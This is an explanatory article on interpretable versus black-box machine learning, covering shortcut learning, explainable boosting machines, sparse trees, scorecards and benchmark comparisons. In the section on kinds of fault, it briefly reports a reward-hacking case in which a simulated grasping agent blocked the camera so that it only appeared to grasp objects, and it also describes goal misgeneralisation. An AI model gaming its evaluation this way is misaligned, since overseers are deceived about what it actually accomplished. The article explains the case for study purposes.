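# Interpretability, accuracy and shortcut learning in machine learning models

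## What are interpretable models, black boxes and shortcuts?

A machine learning model is a rule that a computer works out from examples and then applies to new cases. For example, a model built from the records of past hospital patients can estimate how likely a new patient is to die. Some models are short enough to write on an index card. Others consist of millions or billions of numbers, and a person who could read all of them would still not know why the model gave its answer.

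Researchers studying this difference ask whether models that people can read predict less accurately than models nobody can read, and whether reading a model reveals faults that a good test score hides. If readable models are less accurate, someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up for the chance to find those faults. If they are just as accurate, there is little reason to choose an unreadable one. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, traced the whole demand for readable models to a mismatch between test-set scores and the consequences of errors in real use.

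### Training and testing

Most of the models discussed here learn from labelled examples. Each example has features (a patient's age, blood pressure, past illnesses) and a label, which is what the model learns to predict (died or survived). Training adjusts numbers in the model, called parameters, to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the predictions are from the labels.

A model with enough parameters can memorise its training examples and fail on any others. This is called overfitting. Practitioners guard against it by holding back a random part of the data before training and testing the model on that part afterwards. The model's accuracy on this part is called held-out accuracy, and most published comparisons of models use it or a similar measure.

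Accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, can make a poor model look good when the outcome is rare. If 5 patients in 100 die, a model that predicts survival for everybody is right 95% of the time, even though it cannot tell which patients are at higher risk. Many studies therefore report the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For example, if two patients who died had predicted risks of 0.8 and 0.4, and three who survived had 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six ways to pair a patient who died with one who survived. The model gives the patient who died the higher risk in five of these pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so halving every predicted risk leaves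 it unchanged, even if the risks are then wrong.

When data are split at random, the held-out examples come from the same hospitals, scanners and years as the training examples, but the cases the model is later used on may not. This difference is called distribution shift. It can come from outside, as when shoppers' tastes change, or from the model itself, when people act on its predictions and change what happens next. Held-out accuracy and AUC computed on a random split measure neither kind of shift.

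### Three senses of "interpretable"

An interpretable model is one whose structure a person can read and follow, so the model is its own explanation. Lipton complained that papers used the word without defining it, and he distinguished three senses of it. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) still sort their models by the same three names in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*.

The strictest sense is simulatability. A person can take the inputs, work through the whole model in reasonable time and arrive at its prediction. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, prints an example that an algorithm found in criminal records. It predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

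- a man aged 18 to 20: arrest;
- failing that, anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences: arrest;
- failing that, anyone with more than three prior offences: arrest;
- everyone else: no arrest.

A man of 30 with one prior offence reaches the last line, which takes a few seconds to check. Whether a person can follow a model this way depends more on its size than on its type. Nobody could hold a rule list with thousands of lines in mind, and Lipton thought a compact neural network might well be easier to follow. He also distinguished the size of the whole model from the number of steps needed for one prediction. A decision tree that asks 20 yes-or-no questions in a row can have about a million endpoints, but a single patient passes through only 20 questions, so a person can easily trace one prediction without being able to grasp the whole model. There is no standard way to measure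 simulatability. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) used multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, whereas an earlier study measured how far people's own estimates fell from the true output.

Decomposability is a weaker condition, which requires each input, parameter and calculation to have its own meaning. For example, a model might add 2 points of risk for every decade of age and 5 points for smoking. Each number makes sense alone, and would still do so if the model had 300 such terms, which is too many for anyone to simulate. The inputs must be meaningful too, so a model with a column labelled "feature 117" is not decomposable. A part that looks meaningful can still mislead. In Lipton's example, the weight on flu vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy and weak immunity,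 so it would be a mistake to read the weight as the effect of the vaccine.

Algorithmic transparency, as Lipton uses the term, concerns the learning procedure. When a computer uses least squares to fit a straight line to points with at least two different horizontal values, the error plotted against slope and intercept forms a bowl with one lowest point, which the procedure is proven to find. There is no comparable guarantee for training deep neural networks, the many-layered models behind modern image and language systems.

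Later writers have changed this sense without always saying so. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) gives k-nearest neighbours as its example, a method that looks up the stored cases most similar to a new one and copies their label. Billa and colleagues classify it the same way. We can see how that method reaches an answer, which is different from understanding how it learned. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) goes further and treats the three senses as nested levels, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This contradicts Lipton's definition, because a trial-and-error search may find a four-term formula that anybody can compute by hand, without any guarantee about the search.

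Simulatability and decomposability matter most for finding faults. Even if training provably reaches the best possible fit to the data, the rule that fits best may be wrong.

All three senses also depend on the reader, since a cardiologist and a statistician will find different models easy to understand. Billa and colleagues compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets but did not score how interpretable each one was, because the field has no accepted measure. So when someone claims that "interpretable models are as accurate as black boxes", accuracy is well measured, but the claim still depends on which models they count as interpretable.

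### Black boxes and explanations of them

Rudin calls a function a black box if it is too complicated for any human to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of re-arrest, is secret. If a secret model is simple, publishing it would let people understand it, but a large neural network is too complicated to understand even when its parameters are published.

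The usual response to a black box is a post-hoc explanation, an account of the trained model that a separate method produces. It may be a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most influence the output, or a small linear model that approximates the black box near one case. It may also be a sentence of text or a list of similar past cases. Post-hoc explanations are attractive because they leave the black box and its accuracy unchanged.

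But an explanation is separate from the model it describes, and the two may not match. In the simplest case, the explanation model makes different predictions from the black box. If they match on 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong about the other 10%, and a user cannot tell which group a particular case belongs to.

A closer match does not settle the matter, because two models can give the same outputs by different routes. Rudin's example is a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so an explanation model could reproduce the predictions fairly well with a rule about race, and a defendant would hear that the computer expected his arrest because he is black. The original model never used race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model with race in it to COMPAS scores and concluded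 that COMPAS depended on race. (A model without race among its inputs can still treat racial groups very differently. That is a separate charge, and it needs separate evidence.)

Explanations also leave things out. Saliency maps mark where in an image the network is sensitive, but not what it does with that region. Rudin shows two maps for one photograph, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Lipton describes a system in which one model plays a game while another learns to produce text explanations like those human players had given. Its training rewards resemblance to what people say, so an explanation can be entirely plausible and have little to do with how the first model chose its moves.

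Rudin concludes that explanations "must be wrong", since a perfectly faithful one would be the model itself and would make the black box redundant. This argument holds for explanations meant to replace the whole model, but not for those that describe only a small part of its behaviour. For example, anyone who can run the model can check exactly whether it is true that "with a lower debt, this applicant would have got the loan".

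### Clever Hans and the shortcut

In the early 1900s a horse called Hans appeared to do arithmetic in a Berlin courtyard. His owner, the mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten, asked a question, and Hans tapped out the answer with a hoof. Hans also seemed to read, spell and name musical notes, and he answered strangers' questions when von Osten was away. In September 1904 a group of thirteen men, including a circus manager, looked for tricks and found none.

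*Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911; German edition 1907) describes the tests that solved the puzzle, which Pfungst ran with the psychologist Carl Stumpf in October and November 1904. In one series, the experimenters showed Hans numbers on cards. He tapped the correct number 98% of the time when the questioner knew it and 8% of the time when nobody present did. In another series, Hans wore large blinders. He was right in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he certainly could not.

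Hans was responding to the questioner's posture. He began to tap when the questioner leaned forward very slightly to watch his hoof, and he stopped when the questioner's head jerked up slightly at the right count. None of the questioners knew they were making these movements. Pfungst then confirmed the explanation by deliberately using his posture to control the horse. He asked for 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20 times. He also got Hans to answer 14 when asked for the sum of 3 and 4.

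Von Osten at first supplied blinders that were too small, and in 39 of those 108 trials nobody could be sure whether Hans had peeped round the edge. He got 72% of the doubtful trials right. If Pfungst had counted them as blind trials, Hans would have scored about half without seeing the questioner, far above his true level, and his admirers could have cited this as proof. A test that only partly removes a cue can fail to reveal that a performer depends on it completely.

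Machine learning researchers call a model a "Clever Hans" when it gives right answers for the wrong reason. The more general term is shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real use. A shortcut relies on a spurious correlation, which is a link between a feature (for Hans, the questioner's head movements) and the label that holds in the collected data but breaks elsewhere.

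In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy dropped to chance when the shapes moved to other positions, because it had learned to use position instead of shape. At least three rules would have worked on the original test pictures, based on shape, position or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. More pictures from the same source could not have shown which rule the network was using, just as more ordinary performances would not have shown how Hans got his answers.

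Pfungst could not see how the horse produced its answers, so he had to guess which sense to block. He spent some effort on hearing, which was von Osten's own theory, before he found the explanation. The argument for using readable models to find faults is that a reader might see a dependence on position or posture in the model without first having to suspect it.

### Three kinds of fault

A model that tests well and later performs poorly can have failed for at least three different reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another. People often use "shortcut" or "Clever Hans" for all of these failures.

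Some faults come from how the data were collected. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token that appeared on the scan. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the hospital alone predicted it reasonably well. Testing on scans from a new hospital reveals the fault, and more careful data collection can remove it.

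Other faults start from a pattern that is true. In one well-known dataset, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often because doctors treated them more aggressively. A hospital that relied on this pattern to decide whom to treat would have taken that care away. Testing the model at a second hospital would not reveal the fault if doctors there were equally careful with asthmatics, because the pattern fails only once decisions depend on it. Credit scores have a milder form of the problem. Borrowers with a low ratio of debt to credit limit may well repay more reliably, but as Lipton points out, a borrower can improve the ratio by asking for a higher limit and spending as before. Once lenders act on the ratio, borrowers have a reason to do this, even though it makes them no better at repaying.

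The distinction between these two kinds is not always clear. Image classifiers that recognise cows by the grass around them fail on a cow at the beach, because their training data had too few cows in other settings for them to learn to recognise the animal itself. Nobody made a mistake in collecting the photographs, since cows do mostly stand on grass, and no decision altered the pattern.

The remaining kind, reward misspecification, lies in the goal. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a high score, called the reward, which its designers have to specify or learn from human judgements. The reward is misspecified if some other behaviour earns more than the one the designers wanted, and the agent will then tend to find that behaviour. In 2017, people trained an agent to grasp objects in a simulation by judging how well it did. It learned to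 put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The judges did reward this behaviour, so no spurious feature had misled the agent about its reward, and more training of the same sort would have made it better at producing the false appearance.

In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is correct, but the agent learns to pursue something that merely coincided with it during training, much as the network learned corners instead of stars. From the outside, this looks similar to the failure caused by a wrong reward. If the reward is wrong, a person watching closely can catch the bad behaviour during training, but an agent with a misgeneralised goal behaves well in training and goes wrong only when conditions change.

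## How do the most accurate interpretable models for tables work?

The columns of a table, such as age or temperature, already have a meaning, so a model can be readable if it combines them simply enough. The usual starting point is logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes.

### From straight lines to curves

Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The sum can be any number, while a probability must lie between 0 and 1, so the model works in log-odds. If p is the probability of death, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 0.5 corresponds to log-odds of 0, and a probability of 0.1 to about −2.2. The model is

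log-odds = b0 + w1x1 + w2x2 + …

where b0 is a baseline, the x's are features and the w's are weights. If the weight on age is 0.03, every extra year adds 0.03, whether the patient goes from 20 to 21 or from 80 to 81. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, writes that she knows of no model in health care or criminal justice for which a straight line in age is appropriate. The risk of re-arrest, for example, should fall with age and then level off.

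In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) fitted a curve for age on data from 14,199 pneumonia patients. The risk of death was flat from 18 to 50, rose slowly until 66, then rose quickly until about 90. Logistic regression can approximate this curve if experts first divide age into ranges and each range gets its own weight. Doctors had already done this for these data, using ten age ranges. But when Caruana and colleagues trained their own model on the doctors' ranges instead of the exact values, its AUC dropped by about 0.01, so the ranges had discarded some useful detail.

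A generalized additive model (GAM) replaces each straight line with a curve that it learns from the data:

g(E[y]) = b0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fp(xp)

E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the probability of "yes". The link function g converts it to the scale on which the model adds up its terms, here log-odds. Each fj is a curve for one feature, which a reader can plot to see how the prediction changes across that feature's range. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

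A GAM cannot represent an interaction, which is when the effect of one feature depends on another. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, illustrate this with the function log(x1²x3) + x2x3. The logarithm splits into 2 log(x1) + log(x3), which two separate curves can represent exactly. The product x2x3 does not split, so x2 and x3 interact. Lou and colleagues therefore added terms for selected pairs of features:

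g(E[y]) = b0 + Σ fj(xj) + Σ fij(xi, xj)

A reader can view each pair term as a heat map, with one feature on each axis and colour showing the contribution to risk. In the pneumonia model's heat map for age and cancer, risk is highest for the youngest patients with cancer, while it rises with age for patients without cancer. Models can also include terms for three or more features, but these are hard to draw and there are far more of them to search.

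### How an EBM learns its curves

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a model of this form. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) describes the version in Microsoft's free software package of the same name. Statisticians had fitted GAMs with smooth curves called splines since the 1980s. Chang, Tan and colleagues found in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) that smooth curves can miss sudden jumps in the data. EBMs instead build their curves from many small decision trees.

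Training starts from a model that makes the same prediction for everyone. The procedure takes one feature, say age, and computes the residuals, the gaps between the true outcomes and the current predictions. It then fits a tiny tree to the residuals with age as the only input. By default, the trees in InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* have two leaves, so each makes a single cut. Suppose the model predicts days in hospital and the best cut is at age 67. The current predictions are 2 days too low for patients above 67 and 1 day too high for the others. The procedure applies only part of this correction, 4% by default, so it adds 0.08 days above 67 and subtracts 0.04 days below. It then moves to the next feature, computes new residuals and fits another tree. After the last feature it returns to the first, and it continues until predictions on held-back data stop improving.

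This way of adding small corrections is called boosting, and many black boxes use it too. The trees in those black boxes can mix several features, so nobody can separate the contribution of age from the rest. Each EBM tree uses only one feature, so the software can add up the thousands of trees for age and store the result as a single table, with one value for each age range, that can be plotted as a curve. According to Nori and colleagues, cycling through the features in small steps keeps their order from mattering and reduces the problems that correlated features cause.

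Some bumps in the resulting curve may be accidents of which patients are in the data. The software therefore repeats the training on different random samples of the data and averages the curves, which is called bagging. Caruana and colleagues used 100 repeats for pneumonia, and InterpretML now uses 16 by default. The spread between repeats also gives each point on the curve an error bar. The pneumonia curve dipped above age 100, but the error bars there were wide and few patients were over 95, so Caruana and colleagues suspected mild overfitting.

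Once the single-feature curves are finished, the procedure holds them fixed and searches the residuals for patterns that depend on pairs of features. The pneumonia data had 46 features, which makes 46 × 45/2 = 1,035 possible pairs. Fitting a full heat map for each would take too long, so Lou and colleagues devised a quick test called FAST. It makes one cut on each of the two features, which divides the patients into four groups, and predicts the average residual in each group. It tries every combination of cuts and records the smallest squared error. A pair ranks high if the four averages account for much of the error left by the curves.

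Lou and colleagues tested FAST on 10,000 artificial examples with eleven true pairwise interactions. It took about 10 seconds, whereas the method they thought was probably the most accurate took almost a week. FAST ranked ten of the true interactions at the top of its list but put the eleventh below a false one.

The procedure then keeps the top k pairs and learns a heat map for each with more boosting. Caruana and colleagues chose k by cross-validation, which means training on part of the data, testing on the rest and rotating the parts. They kept 10 pairs, for a total of 56 terms. Lou and colleagues instead based k on the available computing power, and InterpretML now sets it by default to 0.9 times the number of features, which would give about 41 pairs for the pneumonia data. Someone reading a default model may therefore have about four times as many heat maps to check, for reasons unrelated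 to the data.

Finally, the software centres each term by subtracting its average over the training patients and adding that average to the baseline. A positive value then means higher risk than average. Centring also lets people delete a term without changing the average prediction, which matters when they want to edit a learned curve.

This is exactly true for log-odds but only roughly true for probabilities. Suppose a yes-or-no feature moves half the patients from log-odds of −2.2 to −1.2 and the other half to −3.2. Their risks are about 23% and 4%, which average 13.5%. Deleting the term returns everyone to −2.2, a risk of 10%. The average log-odds has not changed, but the average risk has fallen, so the baseline may need a small adjustment.

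### Reading a prediction

To make a prediction, an EBM looks up one value per term and adds them. Take an invented pneumonia patient in a model with a baseline of −2.2, which is a risk of about 10%. Her age contributes +0.35, her very high fever +1.0 and her normal blood test −0.3, and her other terms are zero:

−2.2 + 0.35 + 1.0 − 0.3 = −1.15

The probability is 1/(1 + e^1.15), or about 0.24. A reader can also see how much each term matters. Without the fever term, the total would be −2.15 and the risk about 10%, so the fever accounts for nearly all of her extra risk. The same +1.0 would raise another patient's risk from 50% to 73%, so a term has a fixed effect on the log-odds but not on the probability.

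This is an exact account of how the model reached 24%, but reading a whole model is harder. Caruana and colleagues also trained a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It had 3,956 features and 4,456 terms, and they examined only the six terms that raised the risk most for each of three patients. They argue that fewer than 100 terms usually matter for any one patient, so a doctor can still follow an individual prediction. That seems right, but someone looking for faults would need to check thousands of curves, including those that matter only to rare patients, which would be near the bottom if the terms were sorted by importance.

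### When features are correlated

A more basic problem can arise with only two features. If a table records each patient's temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, a GAM could put the whole effect of fever on the Celsius curve and leave the Fahrenheit curve flat, or split the effect equally between them. It could also make the Celsius curve three times too steep and cancel the excess with a Fahrenheit curve that slopes downwards. All of these models make identical predictions, but someone who looked only at the last model's Fahrenheit curve would think that fever protects patients.

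Statisticians call this redundancy concurvity. It occurs when a curve of one feature can be approximated by a sum of curves of other features. Part of the effect can then move between these curves without changing the predictions much. Centring does not prevent this, because it fixes only the height of each curve.

In *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023) trained neural GAMs, whose curves are small neural networks, on data with two identical features. The models spread the effect over both. When the researchers added a penalty for correlation between the curves' outputs, the models mostly used one feature, but which one varied with the random starting point. When the features were strongly correlated (0.9) but not identical, the penalised models were more likely to rely on the feature that determined the outcome.

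Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, give a less obvious example. They generated an outcome directly from three features, X1, X5 and X6, where X5 was the square of another feature, X3, plus a little noise. A neural GAM given the correct three features had an average test error of 0.528, and one given X3 instead of X5 had an error of 0.539. Random noise in the outcome accounted for about 0.5 of each error, and results varied by about 0.01 between runs. The two models would therefore be hard to tell apart by test error, although the second has a curve for X3, which has no direct effect on the outcome. Zhang and colleagues also show that the penalty used by Siems and colleagues can leave curves that are uncorrelated but still depend on each other nonlinearly. They recommend giving experts several good models instead of one.

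The training method can determine which of these models people see. Chang and colleagues compared the round-robin EBM with a greedy version, which at each step adds a tree for whichever feature reduces the error most. They trained both to predict re-arrest among 6,172 defendants in Florida. The losses were almost the same, at 0.586 and 0.589, but the round-robin model showed a visible effect for race and the greedy model showed almost none. Greedy training uses the strongest features first, and if these correlate with race, they can absorb its effect. Someone checking the greedy model for racial bias could easily conclude that there was none.

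Chang and colleagues recommend the round-robin version because it makes a possible bias visible, so people can investigate it. They do not claim that either model is causally correct. Since February 2024, however, InterpretML's default settings have mixed the two methods, with ten greedy steps for every round-robin step. Its developers warn that this may change the curves, and users can switch the mixing off. The 2020 results do not show how much of the race effect would remain visible under the new defaults.

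Correlated features can also suggest interactions that do not exist. Lou and colleagues gave an irrelevant feature a correlation of 0.95 with a feature in a real interaction, and FAST proposed a pair that included the irrelevant feature. The mistake did little harm in this case, because the false pair's weight shrank quickly once the model learned all its heat maps together.

The curves still describe the model accurately. If race has a flat curve, the model does not use the race column, though its predictions may differ by race. To find a shortcut in a GAM, a reader has to consider related features together.

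### Optimal sparse decision trees

In a decision tree, each path of questions ends in a prediction, known as a leaf. CART, the classic method for building trees, dates from 1984. It is greedy, meaning it picks the question that best separates the outcomes at that step, then repeats this within each branch. It never changes an earlier question, though it may remove branches afterwards.

In an invented example of how this can go wrong, eight patients each take drug A, drug B, both or neither. The drugs work only as a pair and do harm alone, so patients relapse if they take exactly one. A blood test predicts relapse correctly for six of the eight.

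| Drugs taken | Patients | Positive tests | Relapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| A only | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B only | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Splitting on drug A first does not improve the predictions by itself, because half the patients who take it relapse and so do half of those who don't. The same is true of drug B. The test does better, since three of the four patients with a positive result relapse and only one of the four with a negative result does. A greedy method therefore starts with the test. It then splits on drug A in both branches, which gives four leaves and still gets two patients wrong. To get everyone right, it has to split on drug B as well, which brings the tree to six leaves. The best tree splits on drug A and then drug B, without using the test, and gets all eight patients right with four leaves.

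Optimal tree methods compare whole trees, and score each one by

share of training cases wrong + C × number of leaves

where the user chooses C. With C = 0.05, the best tree above scores 0 + 0.20 = 0.20, the greedy tree with six leaves scores 0.30, and the greedy tree with four leaves scores 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.45. GOSDT (Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees) finds the tree with the lowest score. It does not need to build every tree, because it can calculate a limit on how good any tree with a certain beginning could be. If that limit is worse than the best tree so far, it discards the whole group. Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, note that if a user stops the search early, the program reports how far from optimal its current tree could be.

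*Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) shows a 16-leaf tree from CART and a 9-leaf tree from GOSDT for Monk 2, a standard test dataset. At that time, the best methods could handle thousands of cases and tens of yes-or-no features in about ten minutes. McTavish, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles*, sped up the search by first training a boosted black box and using it to guess which parts to skip, though a wrong guess can exclude the best tree. In 2025, Rudin wrote that accurate sparse trees take seconds or minutes to find, even for large datasets.

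A person can see every rule in a small tree. But GOSDT needs yes-or-no features, so someone has to turn age into questions such as "over 67?", and patients aged 67 and 68 may then get different predictions. The tree is also optimal only for the training data and the chosen C, so it may well use a shortcut, though a shortcut is easy to see in a short tree. Once a tree has split on one feature, splitting on a closely correlated one improves it little, so a feature's absence from the tree does not show that it is irrelevant.

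### Scorecards

A scorecard gives whole-number points for a few features, and the user adds them up. An invented card for pneumonia gives 2 points for being 75 or older, 2 for cancer and 1 for rapid breathing, with a baseline of −4. An 80-year-old with rapid breathing and no cancer scores 3, so the log-odds are −1 and the risk is about 27%. A doctor can work this out without a computer and can see every factor on the card.

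A card made the obvious way, by fitting a logistic regression and rounding its weights, can give poor results. If the weights are 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.6, rounding turns them into 0, 0, 0 and 2. For a patient with only the first three features, the original weights add 1.2 to the log-odds, but the rounded weights add nothing. From a baseline of −2.2, the card therefore gives a risk of 10% instead of 27%. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, found that rounding and rescaling can do hard-to-repair damage to calibration, the match between predicted risks and how often the outcome occurs.

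Their method, RiskSLIM, searches directly for the best card with whole-number points. It minimises the logistic loss, which is large when the card assigns a high probability to the wrong outcome, plus a penalty for each feature used. With 20 features and points from −5 to 5, there are 11^20 possible cards, or about 7 × 10^20, so RiskSLIM uses integer programming, which can rule out large groups of cards without testing each one. An earlier method, SLIM, minimises the number of wrong yes-or-no decisions instead. It suits decisions with one fixed cut-off, while RiskSLIM is better when people need the risks themselves. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) notes that SLIM users can also add conditions, such as using at most one of two features.

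FasterRisk, which Liu, Zhong and colleagues introduced in 2022, avoids much of this search. It first finds several good models with few features and ordinary decimal weights. It then multiplies the weights by various numbers before rounding them. In the example above, multiplying by 2.5 gives exactly 1, 1, 1 and 4, with each point worth 0.4 log-odds. Few sets of weights scale exactly to whole numbers, so FasterRisk rounds the weights one at a time and tries to keep the loss low. It produces a collection of cards, so an expert can reject one that relies on a suspicious feature and choose another.

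Scorecards are easy to read because they leave a lot out. A feature adds the same number of points whatever the patient's other features are, unless someone has created a combined feature such as "over 75 and has cancer". Like a tree, a scorecard may omit a feature because another one already covers most of its effect.

### Symbolic regression

The models above all have a form that someone chose in advance, whereas symbolic regression also searches for the form. It tries many formulas built from features, constants and operations such as addition, division and square roots, and looks for short ones that fit the data well. Given people's weight and height, for example, it could discover that an outcome depends on weight divided by height squared. An EBM would need a heat map to show this, and the reader would have to recognise the formula from the colours.

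The search is slow because the number of possible formulas grows very quickly with their length. Billa and colleagues included only one such program, PySR, because of the computing time, and used it only to predict quantities. They classify its formulas as simulatable.

Even a short formula can be hard to understand. In x1/(x2 + x1²), increasing x1 can raise or lower the result depending on the values of both features, so there is no separate curve for x1 that a doctor could compare with medical knowledge. Someone could calculate every prediction correctly by hand and still not notice that the formula treats one group of patients wrongly.

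## Do interpretable models match black boxes on tables?

Rudin calls it "a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability". The word "necessarily" leaves room for datasets on which a black box predicts better. But for tables whose columns have a natural meaning, she writes that after preprocessing there is often no significant difference in performance between complex classifiers (deep neural networks, boosted trees and random forests) and much simpler ones (such as logistic regression and rule lists).

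### The case for each side

People often illustrate the supposed trade-off by plotting accuracy against explainability. Rudin reprints one such diagram from DARPA, the American military research agency, and points out that its axes have no units and that it isn't based on data. She also objects to comparing methods of different ages. If CART, a decision-tree method from 1984, does worse than a deep network from 2018, we learn little about the best trees people can find today.

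Her own evidence comes from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The data included free-text repair tickets and accounting records for cables going back to the 1890s. When the data was held constant, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. But by reading their models, the team found mistakes in the data and false assumptions about how it was generated. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly. The most accurate models they found were sparse and used features that the team had constructed during the project.

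This is good evidence that readable models help during development, but weaker evidence about which model to use at the end, because anyone can also train a black box on the cleaned data.

The best argument for black boxes is that they can represent more patterns. A large neural network or a big collection of trees can approximate anything an EBM can, as well as patterns that involve three or more features at once. With enough data and good training, it should therefore do at least as well. Suppose a machine fails exactly when an odd number of its three switches are on, and each switch is on half the time, independently of the others. Given the positions of only one or two switches, the chance of failure is still 50%. Every curve and heat map in an EBM would be flat, and its AUC would be 0.5, while a neural network could learn to predict every failure. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with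 Localised Architectures* (2026) accepts that GAMs compete well with neural networks on tables, particularly small ones, but argues that they lose accuracy when such high-order interactions dominate.

A decision tree with eight leaves would also predict every failure in this example, and a person could easily read it. The example therefore shows a limit of EBMs, but no short tree could predict every failure in a harder example with dozens of switches. A model that can represent more patterns can also overfit more easily when data are scarce, so we need experiments to find out how often real tables contain patterns that only a black box can use.

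### Direct comparisons

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common machine learning models on twenty datasets. They tuned each model extensively, using 68,500 runs in total, and concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" for tables. Black boxes could still be more accurate on some of the datasets under this conclusion. According to Billa and colleagues, the EBM was among the GAMs that best combined accuracy and readability in this study.

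Other comparisons give similar results. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared the EBM with LightGBM and XGBoost, two widely used programs for boosted trees. On 24 real datasets, LightGBM had an average AUC of 0.9094 and the EBM 0.9080. With 16 synthetic datasets included, the EBM had the best average rank, at 2.75 against 2.80 for LightGBM and 3.20 for XGBoost. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) found that EBMs predicted the size of claims significantly better than XGBoost.

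The systematic review *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) found no statistically significant difference between GAMs and neural networks in recent years. It also found that results from the same paper strongly resembled each other, so it matters who ran a comparison and how, and many results from one paper are weaker evidence than the same number from separate papers.

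Billa and colleagues ran a much larger study, but it cannot show whether there is a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy because it has no black-box baseline. They tested nine methods for regression (predicting a quantity) and seven for yes-or-no classification, with four methods, including EBMs, used for both. On the 137 regression datasets, they found a stable ranking led by EBMs and symbolic regression, and properties of a dataset, such as how linear it is, helped to predict which method would do best. On the 79 classification datasets, no method was consistently ahead and these properties gave no useful guidance, so it makes sense to try several methods when a readable classifier is needed. Methods that search for short models also took much longer to train. Billa and colleagues call this extra computing time an "interpretability tax", but it does not necessarily mean a loss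 of accuracy.

### Tests against the strongest black boxes

The black boxes in most of these studies were boosted trees or ordinary neural networks. Since 2022, researchers have also developed tabular foundation models, of which TabPFN is the best known. Its developers trained the first version on millions of synthetic tables. A user gives the network the labelled rows of a new table and an unlabelled row, and it predicts the missing label without further training. This is called in-context learning. The first version could handle up to 1,000 labelled rows, and version 2.5 up to 50,000.

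Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) built *TabArena*, a benchmark that they update as new models appear. They examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51. Among other things, they rejected duplicates, tables made from images, data generated by a formula and datasets unsuited to a random split. They ran most models with default settings and with 200 random alternatives, and the EBM's developers helped choose the range of settings. They then combined the predictions of several versions of each model (ensembling).

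The benchmark ranks models by Elo, a rating system from chess. Two models "play" each other on a dataset, and the more accurate one wins. A lead of 400 points means that a model should win ten times for every loss, and a random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000. *TabAbax* (2026), a report on one of the competing foundation models, reprints the leaderboard of October 2026, which had 99 entries. Some of them were:

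| Model | Type | Elo, default settings | Elo, tuned and ensembled | Average gap to the best entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Foundation model | 1,957 | – | 4.4% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Foundation model | 1,859 | – | 7.6% |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1,184 | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1,361 | 1,400 | 16.7% |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 1,209 | 1,359 | 17.8% |
| EBM | Interpretable | 1,192 | 1,254 | 20.6% |
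| Linear or logistic regression | Interpretable | 861 | 988 | 33.8% |

The last column uses the tuned and ensembled version of a model where there is one. *TabPFN-3* (2026) gives the formula for the gap. If a model's error on a dataset is 0.10 and the best entry's error is 0.08, the gap is (0.10 − 0.08)/0.10, or 20%. The leaderboard averages this over all datasets. Even the top-ranked model has a gap, because the best entry can be a different model on each dataset.

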